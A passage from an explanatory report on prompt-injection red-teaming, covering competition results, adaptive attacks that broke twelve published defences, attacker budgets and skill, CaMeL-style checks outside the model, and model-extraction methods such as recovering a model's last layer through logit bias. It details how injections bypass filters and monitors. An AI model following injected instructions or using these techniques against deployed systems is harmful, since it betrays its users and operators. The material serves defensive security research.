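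The researchers then tested transfer by rerunning 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open Chinese model, worked on Opus 4.5. Practising on a weak agent therefore helps little against a well-defended one, but an attack that breaks the strongest model is likely to work on many others. Attacks often failed when rerun even on the model they had originally broken, with a success rate of at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models.

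Gray Swan's 2025 competition, which Zou and colleagues described, was much larger, with 1.8 million attempts. It covered agents that use tools but not coding agents or agents that operate a graphical interface, and attackers did not have to hide what they had done. According to Dziemian and colleagues, a model's resistance in both competitions depended more on its family and training than on its general capability.

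### Old attacks and new models

Models have since become better at resisting the attacks from the 2025 competition. In 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark built from them because several generations of Claude models had scored at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise says the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests. However, the stored attacks in Anthropic's July card still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20% of the time.

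The stored attacks give later models an advantage they would not have against a live attacker. People wrote the attacks by watching how older models responded, and nobody revised them when newer models refused. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models, so they can make later models more robust. Anthropic acknowledges that models targeted in a competition typically do worse on its attacks, because participants often tailored the attacks to them, and it now leaves such models out of its comparison. Among Google's models, the stored attacks from the 2026 competition worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been a target, and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but the gap is not a reliable measure of how much.

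Scores can also change when the set of attacks changes. Between July and September, Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate at which attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

Models can rank differently against an attacker trained on the test scenarios than against stored attacks. In July, Opus 5 resisted the stored attacks better than Claude Sonnet 5, where they succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time. In September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and 19.47% on Sonnet 5. That test covered only coding, and some requests to Opus 5 went to the older model, but attacks also succeeded on Opus 5 itself. An operator who chose between the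 two models by their scores on stored attacks could have picked the one this attacker could exploit more easily.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing, as real attackers do. Gray Swan plans more competitions with new scenarios and the latest models, and aims to publish updates every quarter.

An attacker who has learned to exploit an old model can still use that knowledge after the operator upgrades, if the old model continues to answer some requests. Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers that send some requests, mainly about cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The classifiers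 may have passed only the weaker attacks to Fable 5.1, so this does not prove that it would have resisted the others.

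## Twelve published defences tested against attackers who adapt

Researchers who design defences against prompt injection have often tested them on a fixed list of known attacks, as Anthropic did with its stored attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that such tests can be misleading. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally seemed to stop nearly every attack, with methods that learned from each response. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

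Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested eight of the twelve defences on agents in AgentDojo, two on models that only process text, and two against jailbreaks.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one came to working, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces the next batch.

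Gradient methods do this with the target model's own weights, so the attacker needs a copy of them. They calculate which small changes to the text would make the desired answer more likely, try some of them, and keep the best. They work less well on language than on images, because changing one word can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that choosing the changes at random worked about as well as using gradients on a small open model. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence.

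In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacking model proposes a text, receives the response and a score, and tries again, making five attempts per session. After many sessions, training adjusts the model's weights to make texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test case, or at least 160 attempts.

The search method keeps a library of past attempts rather than retraining the attacking model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of these attempts and the agent's responses, then writes eight new versions at a time. Another model scores each result from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.

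The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. They proposed texts, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and then revised their texts.

The scoring step separates search from resampling. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt worked, nearly all the early attempts look equally bad. Nasr and colleagues say their method would then be close to random search, so they also gave it the agent's responses and a score for partial progress.

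### How the defences failed

The table gives the search results for the eight defences tested on agents. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard injection, which stays the same whatever the agent does. A case counts as broken by search if any of up to 800 queries worked, and the median covers only broken cases. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro for every defence except MetaSecAlign, which is a retrained version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

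| Defence | Cases broken by fixed attack | Cases broken by search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
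| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the text the model reads. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. Both are meant to keep the model on the user's task, so the attacks presented the harmful action as something that task required. Spotlighting raised the median number of queries from 13 to 14. RPO, an automatically optimised prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks, did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and attacks using the gradient method succeeded 96% of the time.

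MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers train the model on examples of attacks. The models learned to resist similar attacks, but new ones still worked, often by imitating system messages. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but search succeeded in 96% of cases, although the median number of queries rose to 37, from 14 for the original Llama model. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, where the attack only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, and in every jailbreak case against Circuit Breakers.

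PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes about company procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes. PIGuard was the most resistant of the 12 defences, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it running, compared with 74% without it.

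Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The attacker learned to write text that changed the target's task but still let the model repeat the key. The target then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker's scores stayed low for much of the training, then climbed quickly after it found a few partial successes.

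MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a hidden instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as caused by injected text. An attacking model with no information about the second run still got past MELON in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, by searching for texts that worked only alongside the user's real request. When the researchers gave it MELON's paper and code, it began writing injections that told the agent to behave differently when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. An attacker who keeps trying could therefore succeed in most cases without knowing how the defence works.

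The human attackers beat every challenge in the competition. Of the 29 scenarios that both humans and search attempted, the humans together broke all 29 and search broke 69%. That comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 people tried each scenario, whereas search had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke about 75%, and search did better than the other two.

Most human submissions failed. On GPT-5 with MELON, only 1% to 2% worked, depending on how much reasoning the model did.

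GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the headline result. Search broke 75% of cases on it with no defence, and between 47% and 81% with a defence, depending on which one was used. The 47% was with Spotlighting, which may therefore have helped on this model, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. They expect that running several searches in parallel would also break most cases on GPT-5 Mini.

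### Budgets, feedback and stronger models

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their attacker needed less computing than this suggests. Most successful searches took fewer than 100 queries, and success usually levelled off after 100 to 200. Google DeepMind has measured more directly how success depends on the attacker's budget. Someone attacking a free public agent could easily send a few dozen queries, although each query in these searches also used a large model to write the text and another to judge it.

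The feedback is harder to get. The search had access to the user's request, the agent's full response and, where there was a filter, the filter's confidence score. The people emailing Fiu normally saw nothing. These results are therefore better evidence about an attacker who practises on a copy of the agent than about one who can only write to the live system.

Larger models can be much harder to attack automatically. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 to write injections and improve them through a branching search. They tested 80 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Their best attack worked in 45.2% of runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in 4.7% on GPT-5. The two models differ more in size and training than in age, so the gap alone does not show that newer models are safer.

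The 4.7% is also a per-attempt rate. On GPT-5, at least one of four separate searches succeeded for 30% of the pairings. The 30% figure is the one to compare with the 90% results, which count a case as broken after one success in up to 800 queries. Hofer and colleagues also searched less, allowing roughly 100 candidate texts per search.

GPT-5 tended to ignore injections that openly tried to override the user. Successful injections looked like information the task needed, such as payment details in a bill. GPT-5 often asked for clarification instead of acting, which stops the attack if the attacker can't reply. One all-purpose attack, developed on office, banking and Slack tasks, never worked on GPT-5 in travel tasks. Attacks that the gradient method found on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

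However, better models also write better attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used the weaker GPT-5 Mini to write the all-purpose attacks, the success rate on GPT-5 was 0.4% instead of 4.7%. As with the two versions of Shade, a low success rate on a strong model may be due as much to a weak attacker as to the model's resistance.

### A filter in ordinary code

All 12 defences depended at some point on a model responding correctly to hostile text. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared such defences with a simple program that checks the model's output. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

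They hid three secrets in the instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters off. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and revised its approach after each round. It made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations. With no defence, the chatbot had revealed everything by round nine. The table shows when the attacker caused a severe leak, meaning a score of at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets.

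| Defence | Round of severe leak | Messages by then |
|---|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 | 390 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 | 2,770 |

The leaks came suddenly. Hundreds of messages would produce nothing, or a few words of the instructions, and then one round would yield the secrets. After 25 rounds, the defence in the last row had never scored worse than 0.05, so a tester who stopped there would have thought it nearly perfect.

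The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the chatbot's instructions. Nothing leaked in three runs of 500 rounds with the filter alone, or in three more with the filter and the other defences combined. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.

A result of zero leaks was almost guaranteed, whichever total is right, because the scoring program looked for the same exact matches as the filter. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter, or written it in a simple code, the reply would have passed the filter and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. The experiment shows that hostile text could not stop the filter from applying its rule, but it does not show that the secrets were safe.

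Their claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs a qualification. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so no attack obtained one.

### Why a fixed rule can hold

A model that reads hostile text may do the wrong thing, and an attacker can make this more likely by changing the wording. But if a program blocks every payment to accounts outside an approved list, no wording or number of attempts will get such a payment through.

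This works only if code can fully describe what the rule covers. Deep and colleagues' input screening also used fixed rules in code, along with a model, and it was the first defence to fail. No list of forbidden phrases can cover every way to ask for a secret. An agent's actions are easier to check because a payment has an amount and a recipient, and an email has an address, whatever the agent was told beforehand.

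But a gap in a fixed rule is just as dependable, so an attacker who finds one can repeat the attack until somebody changes the rule.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a whole agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague.

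One model, the planner, receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised, and sends the summary to the colleague. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the notes without passing them to the planner. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The interpreter also records where each piece of data came from, and before making each tool call it can check the call against a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to people who are not allowed to read it.

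If the notes contain an instruction to email the company's files to a stranger, it may mislead the second model, but that model cannot send anything because the program has no step that emails the files, and nothing in the notes can add one. An attacker could rewrite the notes 10,000 times without changing this. He could still corrupt the summary, and if the planner wrote a program with alternative branches, he might also influence which branch runs.

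Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of the 12 defences because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the plan did not depend on the untrusted text. They add that designs like CaMeL suit a limited set of tasks.

Planning in advance also causes most of CaMeL's loss of usefulness. An agent often finds out what it has to do only after reading something, and by then the program is fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL on each one. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 73.2% with GPT-5.5, and from 78.4% to 38.1% with the older GPT-4.1. With Claude Fable 5, it fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% on the tasks the model did not refuse, but from 88.4% to 67.0% on a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance work. Stronger models seem to cope better with the restrictions, but not reliably.

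The same experiments exposed a weakness in how agents pass data to each other. One agent can treat a web page as untrusted but then paste its contents into a request to a second agent, whose planner treats that request as coming from its user. A few attacks succeeded this way with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none did after the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions. CaMeL's interpreter can also fail to track data that affects a result indirectly, when that data determines which branch of the program runs.

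CaMeL's basic separation does not stop an attacker who supplies false facts instead of instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted data that the agent mistook for trustworthy records. This worked 49.1% of the time on an agent running GPT-5.2 without added defences, and 25.0% with CaMeL but no policies on data. With CaMeL's normal policies the rate was still 23.1%, because a bug in the interpreter dropped the labels that marked some data as untrusted. The strictest setting stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without added defences.

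### Other checks outside the model

Some designs try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data as trusted or untrusted, and one of its rules allows a tool call only if the decision to make it arose in a trusted context. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets the model that chooses actions receive information from untrusted text only as a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. An answer in one of these forms cannot contain an injected instruction, although an attacker can still make it false.

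Rules are harder to write for general-purpose tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea and a permission system called Progent to agents that run commands on a computer. Neither adaptation measurably reduced successful attacks. A command line can read, delete or send almost anything, which probably makes it hard to tell harmful commands from useful ones. The test used simplified versions, so it does not show that the full systems would fail.

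There is also little evidence of how checks outside the model perform against attackers who adapt. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that designers have tested these checks mainly on fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made the earlier defences look strong. CaMeL's design is therefore a better reason to trust it than its test scores are.

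Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent on a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. They then wrote an injection to trick the model that updates Progent's permissions, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This attack was a single template written with knowledge of the defence, so it was only defence-aware, although they call it adaptive. They have not yet tested an attacker who searches for a harmful result using only the actions the rules allow.

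## Google DeepMind's test of attack budgets and attacker skill

In their main search experiments, Nasr and colleagues limited every search to 800 queries and used one model to write the attacks. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test that varied the number of queries and the attacking model, as well as how much of the target's response the attacker saw and whether it could carry lessons from one scenario to the next.

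### Sixteen agents sharing notes

The researchers built 100 scenarios, each with tools from two unrelated areas. In one, a user asks an agent to book a chemistry tutor, and the agent also has tools for recording health data. The attacker controls part of the text that the booking tool returns, and wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate.

After the agent reads the injected text, a program scores its next step from 0 to 1. Calling the right tool earns 0.4, and the rest depends on the details. For example, recording the right blood pressure but the wrong heart rate scores 0.82. An attack succeeds only if it scores above 0.99.

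The attacker is a group of 16 agents, all running on the same model, in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 texts per scenario, for a total of up to 320 queries. After each query, the agent sees the score and what the target did, then revises its text. It can post notes for its teammate, read summaries of other teams' notes, and look up the best texts so far on shared leaderboards. Each team starts with a strategy from a store of general approaches, with examples that worked. The search ends as soon as any agent succeeds.

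### What a larger budget achieved

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable Google model in the test.

| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
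| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

A tester who stopped at 150 queries would have found 13 scenarios in which Argon was vulnerable. The remaining 170 queries exposed another 21. Progress would probably have slowed if the agents had only resampled, but it did not. Even if attacks on the remaining scenarios had kept succeeding at the same rate per query, they would have exposed only about 13 more, not 21. The difference could be partly chance, but it could also be a result of search, since the agents tried the stored strategies first and only later concentrated on whatever looked promising for each scenario.

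These figures probably overstate how often the same attacks would cause real harm. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose fairly harmless goals, such as recording a false blood pressure. A model that falls for an injection may still refuse to steal money, and they wanted to measure only whether it follows instructions from the wrong source. They argue that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. However, each test covered only one step. If an attack on Argon needed three steps and each worked independently 34% of the time, all three would work about 4% of the time.

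The researchers also switched off Google's safety classifiers and the other defences that normally surround Gemini models. They left these on in one smaller test, which used 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals. An attacker running on GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of the 80 within 25 queries. The same attacking model broke the same target about 89% of the time when the defences were off, the goals were harmless and the attacker had 150 queries. Since all three conditions differed, the comparison doesn't show how much the defences contributed.

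### A more capable attacker

The next table also gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted, but for different models behind the attack, with the budget held at 150 queries.

| Attacker | Gemini 3.6 Flash as target | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 79% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13% | 82% | 77% | 100% |
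| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3% | 31% | 34% | 87% |

The three Flash models were about equally good attackers, and none of them broke Argon in any scenario. In a separate comparison, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 broke it in about 3% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 1%. Testing Argon with only these attackers would have made it look almost immune.

Attackers can switch to better models while a fixed agent stays the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an attacker of its own ability in 73% of scenarios, but resisted Argon, a stronger attacker, in only 34%. An operator's test results can therefore go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed.

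Kurakin and colleagues read the attackers' records to see what Argon did better. Its agents checked the leaderboards more often and converged sooner on promising texts. They were also better at making the unwanted action look like something the user's task required, and at rewording a text that had aroused suspicion. The researchers suggest that this skill is correlated with general hacking ability, since Argon also scored far above the other attackers on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The evidence is weak because there were only five attacking models, and GLM-5.3 was no better at injection than Kimi K3 despite scoring 54% on ExploitBench to Kimi K3's 32%.

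More attempts don't necessarily make up for a lack of skill. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) used Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, to write and revise injections for AgentDojo. When Qwen3.6-35B was also the target, the share of scenarios broken rose from 10.4% with a standard injection to 68.2% within 601 attempts. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the share rose only from 4.1% to 6.2%, or from four to six of 97 scenarios. A model that other researchers had trained specifically for injection broke five against Haiku. Haiku 5.5 may be very robust, but this comparison included no attacker as capable as Argon.

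Even a capable attacker can use its attempts on less effective techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's safety report for Gemini 4, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 adaptive attempts in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, text that imitates a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood the attacks in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough.

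### The same number of queries, with and without learning

A larger query budget gives an attacker more chances to get lucky and to learn from earlier attempts. To separate these effects, OpenAI compared two ways of using the same number of queries. The target was a GPT-5-series model with a rule in a high-priority message, and the attacker wrote lower-priority messages meant to make it break the rule. The attacker wrote these messages either independently or in sequence, seeing what each had done. More queries helped in both versions, but the sequential attacker succeeded in more cases with the same number of queries, and its lead was largest when the budget was large.

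One of OpenAI's examples shows why. The target had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, and the attacker learned to split the possible PINs into groups and use each query to narrow them down. If every answer halves the possibilities, 14 queries can find one PIN among 10,000. Random guesses that ignore earlier answers would take 10,000 on average. The method works only because the PIN stays the same, since earlier answers would not help if it changed after every query.

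Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how attackers' cumulative success rate rises over 15 attempts. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets in 21 scenarios. In one, the target reviews a conference paper, and the attacker writes the author's rebuttal to get a weak paper accepted. In another, the target is a coding assistant whose context contains an earlier user's password. The attacker had access to its earlier attempts and the target's replies, while the target started afresh each time. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker had succeeded by each attempt, with 315 runs per target.

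| Target | Attempt 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 attempts, which the full paper revises.

Repetition alone could explain this rise, even if the attackers learned nothing. Only three of the 945 first attempts worked, so the first-attempt success rate is very uncertain, and a true rate close to 1% could account for the whole increase. The researchers therefore ran a direct comparison on three scenarios, with 15 attempts in each run. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while those who could see neither had no successful runs.

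That is strong evidence that memory helped, although the attackers without memory may have wasted attempts by repeating themselves. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful, because the attacker had repaired the code that the target approved. Learning also seemed to depend on skill. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 only two, in the same number of runs. GPT-5.4 may have been less able to use the feedback, or it may have been less willing to attack, since Jain and colleagues note that attacking models sometimes refuse.

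In a further experiment, they gave the target a memory as well. The attacker's successes fell from 31 of 54 runs to 17, and to eight when they also told the attacker that the target had a memory. Almost all of the first drop came from one scenario, in which the target extracts tasks from meeting notes and successes fell from 13 of 18 to one. Successes fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at five in the paper-review scenario. Memory can evidently help a defender, as it seemed to help Fiu, but not against every kind of attack.

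### Lessons from earlier scenarios

In most of Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the attackers started each scenario with the same stored strategies. In one experiment, the researchers added to the store after each success, so later searches could draw on earlier ones. The attackers had 150 queries per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows how often the model resisted.

| Strategy store | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
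|---|---|---|
| Always empty | 91% | 35% |
| Filled beforehand, never updated | 73% | 34% |
| Empty at first, updated after each success | 61% | 5% |

When Argon could carry lessons over from one scenario to the next, the target's resistance fell from 35% to 5%. This is perhaps the clearest measurement of how much a fixed target helps an attacker. The store held successful texts as well as general descriptions, so the gain comes partly from search and partly from something close to replay. The 150-query limit also understates the attacker's experience, because by the hundredth scenario Argon could draw on lessons from thousands of earlier queries to the same model.

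The prepared strategies came from attacks on an older version of Gemini. They helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to Argon, which could apparently work out equally good ones itself. Lessons from the current target helped both attackers more than lessons from its predecessor. The researchers don't report an attacker that kept learning while it attacked Argon. Their 66% for Argon comes from a fixed store, so an attacker that kept learning might well have broken more scenarios.

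Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, found a similar benefit with only ten attempts per scenario. They gave an attacker a library of strategies from earlier training and notes from other scenarios on the same target. This raised the average success rate by 19.8% with one attacking model and 17.8% with another, compared with an attacker that remembered only the current scenario. A weaker attacker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained more from the library alone. Its success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%, though on only 21 scenarios.

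Exact copies of an attack lose much more of their effectiveness when the target changes. Jain and colleagues resent the messages from 62 successful runs, unrevised and in the same order. They worked 67% of the time on the model they had first succeeded against and an average of 12% of the time on the other two. Results varied widely with the direction of transfer. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% of the time, whereas attacks that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 only 5% of the time. An operator who swapped one of these two models for the other would therefore have gained either a lot of protection against repeated attacks or almost none, depending on which model came first.

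### What the attacker can see

Kurakin and colleagues normally hid the target's written reasoning from the attacker. When they showed it to an attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance fell from 73% to 61% for a target running on the same model and from 100% to 92% for Argon. This weak attacker had never broken Argon before, but it succeeded in eight scenarios once it could read why its attempts were failing. The effect on the two older Flash models was only two percentage points, perhaps too small to distinguish from chance.

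The numerical score, which gives credit for partial progress, is probably a bigger advantage. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant would not have that score.

An attacker who gets less feedback can still succeed against a weaker target. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that learned only how many times each attack text had worked across a set of user requests. The target was GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, the filter that had best resisted the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. A standard injection never worked, but after six rounds of revision the attacks worked in 28.0% of cases. Doubling the number of rounds raised this only to 30.8%. Success rates for three attacking models ranged from 24.9% to 28.0%, so attacker skill mattered much less than in Google DeepMind's test. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, the attacks worked in only 4.6% of cases after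 six rounds.

The attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues also told it why each text had failed and what score the filter had given that text. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent ignored. Google DeepMind's score is probably a better guide because it measured how close the agent came to the action the attacker wanted. An attacker with a private copy of the agent could calculate much the same score, because they could see all of the copy's tool calls.

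## Copying the target: extraction studies and an office vending machine

The *Conartist* researchers practised on a private copy of an agent. One way for an attacker to get such a copy is extraction, which means using queries to recover a hidden part of a system, such as its instructions, its behaviour or some of its weights. Extraction works best on a fixed target, because answers collected in January and June come from the same system only if nobody has changed it in between.

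### Three queries to copy a simple filter

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that extracting a simple model can take very few queries. Companies such as Google and BigML let customers train a model on their own data and charge other people for its predictions. The services returned a precise probability with each prediction.

Logistic regression, a common type of model, multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results, plus a constant called the bias. It then turns the total, *z*, into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Anyone who sees *p* can calculate *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided that no equation follows from the others.

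Suppose a spam filter counts only links and exclamation marks, and an attacker sends it three messages:

| Links | Exclamation marks | Probability of spam | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.9% | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 23.1% | −1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 18.2% | −1.5 |

The first row gives the bias, −2. A link adds 0.8 to the total and an exclamation mark adds 0.5, so those are the weights. If the filter blocks anything above 50%, the attacker can now calculate, without sending anything the filter's owner could see, that a message with two links will score 40% and get through, but that adding one exclamation mark will raise the score to 52% and get it blocked.

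Tramèr and colleagues used 650 and 1,485 queries to copy two logistic regression models on Amazon's service. The second copy took about two and a half minutes. Copying two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. At BigML's prices, 4,013 queries cost between 40 cents and $20. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, though the researchers had trained the originals in their own accounts.

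In the attack on logistic regression, the attacker can choose every query in advance, without adapting to the answers. Hiding the probabilities slows extraction. Given only the predicted category, the researchers could still match several types of model on more than 99% of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### One layer of a language model

Nobody has found a way to solve for all the weights of a large language model like this. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

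The internal state is a list of *h* numbers, typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* patterns. If an attacker collects the scores for more than *h* random prompts, each list after the first *h* is a combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find *h* by counting the lists before this starts. The same data also gives the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates that the outputs do not determine.

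OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but a feature called logit bias let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time and compared them with a fixed fifth to recover the full list of scores.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
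| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had permitted the test, confirmed the sizes. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the probabilities it reported. A user in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, dated the change to 3 March. Extraction was still possible but took more queries, about 15 times as many per score with the researchers' most precise method that works without probabilities. The probabilities that remain available also reveal a little. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that the 20 returned by a single request were enough to tell which number format a model used.

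Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for that layer. An attacker who wants to rehearse against an agent would do better to copy its instructions or behaviour.

### Hidden instructions

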